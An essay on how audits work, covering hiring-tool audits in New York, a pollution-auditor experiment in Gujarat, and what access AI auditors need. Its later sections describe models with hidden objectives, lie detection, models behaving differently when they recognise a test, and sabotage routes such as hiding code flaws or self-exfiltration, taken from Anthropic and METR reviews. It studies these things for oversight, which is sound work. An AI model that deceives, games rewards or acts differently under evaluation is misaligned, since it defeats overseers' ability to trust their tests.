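Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more under the existing law. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. The law's text seems to support the Comptroller's reading, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations and doesn't require a complaint first. However, it doesn't specify how the department should get evidence from an employer who claims to be exempt.

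### Changes in 2026

The department has since become more aggressive in general. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm names algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in the autumn that stressed enforcing existing laws.

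It's unclear how much of this effort will go into Local Law 144, because the department is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but it did not change the definition of a hiring tool or add a pass mark.

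### When an audit becomes a formality

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, gave the best-known account of how audits can become empty. Audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and Power argued that people trusted them more than the evidence justified. Auditors who can't easily judge the work tend to check an organisation's procedures and paperwork instead. The organisation learns to produce whatever they can check, while the real work may change little. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" because they reassure people whether or not they find anything.

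Power's criticism applies only partly to New York's audits. An impact ratio measures what happened to applicants, which is better than checking whether the employer has a fairness policy, and the result can be unfavorable. The audits become a formality afterwards, because nobody has to respond to the result. Power's description better fits the department's own check of the 32 companies, which produced a reassuring result without much examination.

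On the other hand, employers would have little reason to withhold an audit that was only a formality, so any who are hiding bad results must think the numbers could hurt them. The law may therefore be a formality for employers with good ratios, who can publish them at little risk, while those with bad ratios avoid it.

### The defence of a weak first law

Supporters can reply that a first law was bound to be weak and that this one created things a better law will need. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but accept that it created a market for auditors and led to more public information about some hiring tools. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection also held a briefing for the new audit industry, the *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*.

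Some auditors have drawn lessons from the law for other places. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their firm built to run the required tests, and discuss problems with the law's data requirements and its choice of groups and measures. They have a commercial interest because they sell this kind of work, but they also know where the rules are hard to apply.

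The public record has also grown. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) set out to analyse every audit published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Without the law, probably few of the figures in these reports would have become public. Researchers can use them to study how auditors choose their data and present their results.

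This defends the law well as an experiment, but it is less convincing about the law's effect on applicants. Employers choose what enters the record, so nobody can tell from it whether discrimination has fallen. Auditors who start out under a weak law may also become attached to it. Those who have learned to sell a cheap calculation might not welcome a rule that made them test whether a tool picks good workers.

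### The five questions

The employer is accountable for the tool, even though a vendor usually built it and knows more about it. It is accountable to applicants, who can read the audit results but can't demand an explanation, and to the city department that enforces the law, which has mostly waited for applicants to complain. An outside auditor calculates the published rates, but the data come from the employer or vendor. The law prescribes how to calculate the impact ratio but sets no minimum for it. Employers can be fined for a missing audit or notice, but a low ratio has no legal consequence unless someone acts under a discrimination law.

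Adding a pass mark would fill the law's most obvious gap, but it might not help much on its own, because employers could still decide that they were exempt, and those with ratios below the mark would have one more reason to do so. It might be better to first require every employer that uses hiring software to tell the city which tool it uses and, if it claims an exemption, why. The department could then investigate suspicious claims, whereas at present an employer can claim the exemption simply by publishing nothing.

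## Who chooses and pays the auditor: a field experiment in Gujarat

Employers and software vendors in New York choose and pay their own auditors, as companies in most industries do. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to please it, but outsiders can rarely show that this changes the auditor's reports, because they don't know the true figures. Pollution is an exception, since a second person can measure it again. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used repeat measurements to compare two ways of hiring auditors at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

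### The old rules and the new ones

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to send a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm visits the plant three times a year and takes samples of its wastewater and chimney smoke. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

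But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably reporting samples they had never taken.

Working with the regulator, the researchers placed a random half of the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

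- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A common pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

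The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges took readings at some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' accuracy under both sets of rules.

### False reports and real emissions

The clearest results are for particles in chimney smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, and 73 percent of their readings fell just below it, between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59 percent were over the limit and only 19 percent were in that range.

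The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the colleges' readings did not, as they would have if plants had been complying as cheaply as possible. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which makes sense if some auditors simply wrote down a passing number.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

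Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Under the new rules, they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, which is a reason to doubt that AI audits can be made reliable mainly by certifying the right firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports a 28 percent reduction in air and water pollutants. But the study found a clear fall only in water pollution. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules,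 and falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped.

The reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest audits seem to have changed the behaviour of the plants most likely to face these threats.

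### Which change made the difference

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the treatment group got all four. There were too few plants to test each change on its own.

Any of the four changes could have helped. Random assignment stopped plants from shopping for a lenient auditor, and the fixed fee meant that auditors could afford to take the samples. The repeat readings made lying riskier, and the bonus rewarded accuracy. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the bonus helped, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped just as the bonus began. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison, since something else may have changed at the same time. The repeat readings also seem to have mattered. Audit firms with a client that the colleges had recently checked reported more accurately at plants under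 the old rules, where they had not expected checks, but not at plants under the new rules, where checks were already routine.

The changes may also have depended on one another to work. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would win business despite the occasional check. If auditors were paid more but never checked, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers.

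The experiment therefore doesn't show that changing who pays is enough. *Outsider Oversight*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors, summarises it as showing that audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a pool of money distributed by the government. This summary leaves out the other changes, and the money actually came from funds raised for the study. A government that relied on it might set up a common fund and never check the auditors' work.

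Gujarat kept random assignment. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants across the state, according to J-PAL. The plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed fee, but they can't choose the auditor. India's national Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, also require random assignment and leave fees to later guidelines. However, an auditor's tasks under the same rules include audits that a company itself assigns, and it's unclear how this fits with the random assignment requirement.

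### HireVue and pymetrics

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on video interviews and games. After critics accused the company of bias, it hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of the software, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging case and warned that this one was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. HireVue (2021) announced in a press release that ORCAA had audited "a representative use case" and found that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

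People disagree about who set the audit's scope. HireVue's chief data scientist told The Markup for *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company was open to any kind of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on one case. *Outsider Oversight* says HireVue controlled the scope. Both accounts may be partly right, since ORCAA seems to have wanted a narrow audit and HireVue had a say in which case it covered.

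ORCAA mostly interviewed people and reviewed documents. It spoke to HireVue's staff, a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, but did not examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup. HireVue said it had not restricted access. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which problems the company had fixed.

HireVue's software set aside about 5 percent of videos for a person to score. The audit led to the useful discovery that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. HireVue responded by having the software score those answers, which closed the gap in rates but doesn't show that the new scores are fair.

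*Outsider Oversight* reports that HireVue published the eight-page report on its website but required readers to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see it. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that HireVue's chief executive denied that the company had mischaracterised the results.

The report is fairly frank about its limits, and nothing suggests that ORCAA invented a result, as auditors in Gujarat did. The problems were the audit's narrow scope and the audited company's control over how the public heard about it.

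Another hiring company, pymetrics, paid Northeastern University for an audit by a team of computer scientists. The company claimed that it checked its models against the four-fifths rule before clients used them and retrained any that failed. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), Wilson, Mislove and colleagues examined in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* whether pymetrics carried out this check correctly and whether its assumptions about the data or the training could undermine it.

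This audit had better terms than HireVue's. The team had access to source code and data and did not tell pymetrics in advance which tests it would run. The team's web page, *Algorithm Audits*, includes the contract and a lightly redacted report. But *Outsider Oversight* objects that pymetrics helped to frame the questions. Four pymetrics employees also later joined the auditors in writing a paper about the audit, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues).

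The audit tested whether pymetrics met a standard that the company had adopted, not whether its games identify good workers. New York's bias audits don't test this either, and *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that fairness tests often assume that a tool is competent. An auditor could therefore answer the agreed question honestly without finding out what applicants most need to know.

Neither company had to order an audit, and many other companies don't order one. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because a company's lawyers fear she will find a problem the company can't fix, and it could then no longer claim ignorance. Voluntary audits therefore probably give too favourable a picture of the industry, even if every auditor is honest.

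### Facebook's privacy assessments

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. A settlement that became final in 2012 required Facebook to get an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid it.

Under the FTC's order, the main question was whether Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. But PricewaterhouseCoopers judged the controls against criteria specific to Facebook, starting from management's own description of the programme. In its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, it concluded that the controls were effective. Facebook had learned in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained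 Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. The public has seen only redacted versions of the assessments.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle new FTC charges. The order lets the FTC remove an assessor as well as approve one, though Facebook still pays the assessor. It also requires the assessor to gather and test evidence instead of relying mainly on what management says. The FTC apparently concluded that a veto over the choice of assessor had not been enough.

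### Safeguards from other industries

*Outsider Oversight* reviews research on auditors in other industries, and much of it is consistent with the Gujarat study. Car owners who can choose their inspectors favour lenient ones. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives to whom they also sold other services.

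The evidence for making companies change auditors regularly is more mixed, because a new auditor has to learn how the company works. Gujarat's old rules already set a three-year limit, which didn't prevent false reports. Raji and her co-authors would prefer a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay. They also propose an oversight board like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned consulting fees from it.

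Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of frontier AI developers disclose their financial ties, that lead auditors be barred from owning shares in a company they audit, and that audit firms avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other industries often cap a single client's share at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, which may be too strict for AI because there are so few frontier developers.

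They also want standard contract terms on access, independence and reporting, so that a developer can't shop around for the auditor who will accept the weakest ones. People moving between developers and audit firms would have to wait through a cooling-off period. Because experts are scarce, someone who had recently left a developer might still do a narrow technical task if someone else led the audit.

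Disclosure is probably the weakest of these safeguards. Before the experiment in Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the old system produced unreliable information. The false reports continued even though everyone knew about the conflict of interest. The regulator mostly responded by giving the reports only a cursory review.

Payment for audits could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues find insurers promising because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, though an insurer may care little about harms that its policies don't cover. The researchers don't recommend one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

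Auditors paid from a common fund would still need developers to let them test the next model, so they might soften criticism to keep that access. This applies to non-profits such as METR as well as to firms that charge a fee. The fund would help more if auditors also had a right of access that developers could not withdraw.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder for frontier AI than for textile plants. Only a few organisations audit frontier AI, and they specialise. Apollo Research mainly tests for deception, for example, and SecureBio for biological risks, so a lottery could easily send a developer the wrong experts. A regulator could instead choose at random among the qualified auditors in each speciality. It could also assign them for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for industries where auditors take a long time to learn a client's business.

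### From chimneys to models

Repeat readings worked in Gujarat because each pollutant had a legal limit and the colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points and with the same methods. A single difference might have been due to chance, but an auditor whose readings were consistently lower than the colleges' was probably not telling the truth.

AI models are harder to check this way. Two honest evaluators may get different results because one gave the model better tools or spent longer trying to draw out a dangerous ability. The developer may also have changed the model between the two tests. Even for Epic's sepsis model, the same scores gave three different accuracy figures under three standard definitions of sepsis. There may be no agreed way to test a claim such as "this model will not deceive its developer". A bonus for matching a second evaluator's result could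 then reward auditors for copying that evaluator's methods, including the mistakes.

Some AI audits could still be checked in much the same way. A second auditor can rerun a test on the same version of a model, or recalculate an impact ratio from the same hiring records. When the conclusion is a matter of judgment, a reviewer can at least confirm that the auditor ran the tests and read the documents cited in the report. Such a review would have caught the auditors in Gujarat who took no samples.

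The lack of agreed measurements may make it more important who chooses the auditor. An auditor can more easily please a client when no second reading can prove the report wrong, and can do so without lying by asking an easier question. Assigning auditors at random reduces that temptation even where tests can't be repeated, but only if the company doesn't also set the audit's scope. Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for third-party audits has this conflict of interest, though they caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The fall in pollution may be especially hard to reproduce, because it probably depended on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity.

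## How much access an auditor needs: experiments with models

An auditor whom the company can't choose or dismiss may still miss a serious fault if the company gives them too little access. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside evaluators of leading commercial models got little more than that. Researchers have since begun to measure how much difference deeper access makes, and the difference depends heavily on what the auditor is looking for.

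### What queries can't prove

Auditors can prove that a fault exists by querying a model, but they can't prove that it's absent, because they can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might change its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, an auditor can compare many answers and report finding no difference. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can check whether they contain information about the user's politics. If a separate program can't predict the user's politics from the activations, the model probably can't tailor its answers in this way. This is stronger evidence, though not proof, because the methods for reading activations are imperfect.

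Inside access also helps auditors find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. They can use the weights to calculate how a change to the input would affect the output, which is much faster than trying changes blindly. Many attacks found this way look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way, but researchers developed them on openly available models and then tried them on the commercial ones. They therefore exposed the weaknesses without seeing either company's weights.

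This access also lets auditors train the model further. Developers try to remove harmful abilities, but a few new training examples can undo almost all of that work. An auditor who can't do this training won't find out what a thief could do with stolen weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. Auditors can use it on any kind of model and repeat their queries easily. The paper also states that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This claim is the weakest part of the defence, because it assumes that the auditor tests the same system customers use and that the system behaves the same way during a test.

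### A model with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) staged a contest between auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a chatbot using a second model, called a reward model, that scores its answers. The researchers taught a language model about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that this second stage had not covered, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores.

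Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send queries to the model and did not find it.

The training data probably helped a great deal, because the researchers had trained the model on documents about the reward models' mistakes. A team that sees only the model's answers may notice some odd habits but has little evidence that they share a cause. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the contest can't show which mattered more. Since it was the only team with so little access, its failure may also have been partly bad luck. An objective that a model acquired by accident might not leave such an obvious trace in the data.

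### Access, queries and computing power

A contest between four teams also can't show how much access is enough, or whether an auditor could make up for missing access in another way. To study this, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, replaced the human auditors with software they could run thousands of times.

The researchers call this software a probe, a neural network that takes in whatever the auditor can see and predicts the answer to the audit question. They train it on examples whose answers they know, then score it on new ones.

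The researchers varied the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries, and the probe's size, which represents the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the scores or probabilities behind that answer, and further levels added the model's activations. A model computes its answer in a series of layers, so the researchers could reveal the activations one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

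They then drew level curves, each connecting combinations of resources that produce equally good audits. If a curve passes through both "much access, few queries" and "little access, many queries", the auditor can make up for less access with more queries. If the curve runs parallel to the axis for access, more access makes no difference.

The researchers did this for three tasks:

- **Fairness gap:** estimate how far apart a model's average predictions are for two groups. They trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes.
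- **Substituted answers:** detect whether a developer has reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different one. They trained another 1,500 small models for this.
- **Lies:** detect whether a chatbot's reply is a lie. They used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (essentially the weights).

The table shows how much each resource helped. It gives the average error of the estimate for the fairness gap and the AUC, also used for Epic's sepsis model, for the other two tasks. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

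| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is fairly large | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Substituted answers | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, but not if the probe sees only final answers | Rarely helps |
| Lies | AUC rises by 0.13 with the first layer revealed, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer | AUC rises by 0.17 without access to layers and 0.06 with it | AUC rises by at most 0.035 |

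### Measuring a fairness gap

Access matters little for measuring the fairness gap because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and even a black-box auditor can see those outputs. The main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, which gives an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. An auditor who doesn't know these rates tests the tool on 50 men and 50 women. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true gap, is

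√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.10

The true gap is also 0.10, so the auditor could easily find no gap, or one twice as large. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the standard error falls to about 0.02. The gap is then more than four times the standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Seeing the tool's activations for the original 100 applicants would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from which applicants were in the sample.

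The largest samples that Goyal and colleagues used for this task had 50 queries per group, which may partly explain why extra queries helped so much. For New York's bias audits, the result suggests that auditors need additional hiring records more urgently than the vendor's code.

### When the auditor sees a different model

A company can pass an audit by showing the auditor a model that its customers don't use. The company usually knows which account belongs to the auditor, so it can send that account's queries to a more cautious version, or add a filter that it doesn't apply to ordinary users.

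Something similar happened in April 2025 on LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. A version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation came second, but Meta released a different version to the public. Meta had described the version it entered as experimental, and a ranking is not an audit, but anyone who chose the released model because of its rank was relying on votes for a different version.

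The experiment on substituted answers tests a narrower form of this deception. When the probe saw only the model's yes-or-no answers, it did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. An auditor who sees only the answer can't recognise a false one without already knowing how the model should respond. Access to the raw score behind the answer helped, as did access to the last layer and the first layer. The first layer is closest to the input, so it may contain traces of the real query that later layers have lost.

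Detection also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs that were similar to the real one and produced the opposite answer with similar confidence. In another version, they took the nearest input with the opposite answer. The model was unusually unsure about those inputs, so an auditor could catch nearly all the substitutions from the raw score alone.

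An auditor could open ordinary accounts under other names and compare the answers, but this isn't possible before a model's release, and the company's terms may forbid it. Cryptography might help before release. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a company publish a digital fingerprint of its model and later prove that the audit used that model, without revealing the weights. Such proofs take far more computing power than running the model, and the company would still have to show that its customers get the same model.

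### Detecting lies

For the lie detection task, the researchers used records of chatbots judging whether simple statements were true. Hidden instructions told the chatbot either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the chatbot had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the hidden instructions.

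In the study's clearest example of a trade-off between records and access to the model, the probe's average AUC was 0.92 with 100 records and one layer of activations, and 0.90 with 3,000 records and no layers. A company that withheld all layers would therefore have to supply 30 times as many records, and the auditor would still do slightly worse. The average AUC was highest, at 0.98, with both the layer and the 3,000 records.

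The results behind these averages varied by model. The probe reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model when it used the text of the replies alone. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, and Mistral was the only one of the four for which extra records could make up for the missing layers. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

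The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where a chatbot under pressure changed the answer it gave under neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. With access to the layers, training on more records usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies.

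One explanation is that the probes had partly learned to detect the effects of an instruction to lie, rather than lying in general. An auditor who trusted such a detector because of its 0.99 score could wrongly clear a model that deceives people without being instructed to.

### The limits of small simulated audits

The models in the first two tasks each took five numbers as input and had only 865 parameters, while the largest probe had about 200,000. No auditor of a frontier model will have a probe hundreds of times larger than the model itself, so the finding that a larger probe helps with fairness may not apply to frontier models. The researchers also used artificial data, whereas real applicants differ in ways that are harder to sample.

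The probes learned from examples with known answers, an advantage that real auditors lack. For the fairness task, they trained on more than 1,100 models whose true gaps the researchers had measured. An auditor who wants to know whether a new commercial model deceives its users has no such collection. The published level curves also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, and an auditor usually can't tell which of 64 results is the best.

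In other ways the study may underestimate auditors. The probes could not choose each query based on the last answer, as a person would, and none could inspect the weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources. The exact figures are therefore a poor basis for a legal standard. The difference between the tasks seems more likely to hold up, because it has a simple explanation. An auditor can detect a fairness gap from the outputs alone, but can't distinguish a well-chosen false answer from a real one that way.

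### Models that recognise a test

An audit can also mislead when the company is honest but the model behaves differently during tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for when a model recognises an evaluation and changes its behaviour as a result. The audit is then a poor guide to how the model will act in ordinary use, and asking more questions of the same kind won't fix this.

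The latest AISI figure comes from a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. A model may consider this possibility and then act as it would have anyway, so the figure doesn't mean that 96 percent of the results were wrong.

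There is less evidence on how much behaviour changes, and it is mixed. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports giving Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. Peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task.

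Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. This may also explain the change in Fable 5.2, because the added line mentioned both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour.

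A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and auditors then need access to its internals to notice. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the internals of Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judging model found that such awareness had shaped a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The post objects that Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That criticism seems fair, because readers can't correct for a bias without knowing its direction.

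More realistic tests should help, and AISI has built a tool that simulates the conditions of real use. But better models may learn to recognise those tests too. Auditors could instead compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Only the company has these records, however, and they may contain users' private conversations.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies resist deeper access partly because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Leaked weights could also endanger the public, since whoever gets them could remove the model's safeguards.

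These concerns are reasonable, but black-box access carries some of the same risks. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders have used ordinary queries to extract training data, work out features of a model's design and copy its abilities into other models. A company that sells access to the public already accepts these risks from its users, who have usually promised it much less than an auditor would.

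The weights don't have to leave the company's servers for an audit. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors send their analyses through a programming interface and receive the results but can't copy the model. Alternatively, auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one.

Deciding which results are safe to release is difficult. A small subset of the weights reveals little, but some calculations that combine weights with activations could let an outsider reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. Someone other than the company should probably make the final decision, since a company could otherwise call any awkward request a security risk.

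Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company, as selected evaluators now do in some form at Anthropic and OpenAI. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors routinely handle confidential accounts. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors are, because rivals regularly try to recruit those employees. But nuclear inspectors and financial auditors work under treaties and laws that punish misconduct, and it is less clear that a confidentiality agreement alone would restrain an AI auditor as effectively.

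Privacy is a harder problem for records of real use than for weights. A company could remove names from conversations, but people often reveal who they are in what they write. It could instead run the auditor's analysis itself and return only totals, though the auditor would then have to trust the company to run it correctly.

While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The later experiments support it to some extent for fairness gaps, where a company could reasonably offer more queries instead of internal access. To help an auditor detect lies, the company might reveal one layer and keep the rest secret. But no number of queries helped the probe detect substituted answers when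 it was given only the final answer, so an auditor who suspects substitution shouldn't accept extra queries in place of access.

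## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Since 2025 Anthropic has let METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, read private versions of its risk reports and publish reviews of them. An outsider with this access can compare what a company tells the public with what it writes internally. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, and each time accepted the main conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe was low. But METR grew more critical of the evidence, and in November it found that the August report had understated how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

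### The pilot report of 2025

In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's control. It thought these unlikely for three general reasons: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

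METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was very low. METR read the unredacted report and an internal review by another Anthropic team, sent written questions and interviewed staff. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the report's argument depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. The public can read the list but not Anthropic's responses.

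METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic relied partly on Opus 4 being unable to hide a complicated plan. METR thought the model could in theory act on bad goals almost by instinct, without writing out a plan. METR considered this unlikely, and the possibility only slightly reduced its confidence.

Anthropic's redactions were fairly small and mostly covered how it trains its models. METR judged them justified and said that only one group affected its assessment: details of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this material, and the final report includes some of it.

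The review also changed the report before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic fixed some of the problems METR had raised, though a few of the issues in the final version were new. This improved the report, but readers could no longer see how many faults Anthropic had missed on its own. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review.

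### Two reviews in the spring of 2026

The March review covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found several supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a developer doesn't have when deciding whether to release a model.

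This time METR published two reviews, one of the report it first received and one of a revised version, and recommended that readers use the first. It did the same in May. This arrangement lets companies correct their mistakes while still letting the public see what they originally wrote.

The May review dealt with a different danger in Anthropic's February risk report, that a model might automate research and development in some field, including AI itself. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low, citing a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and badly framed questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

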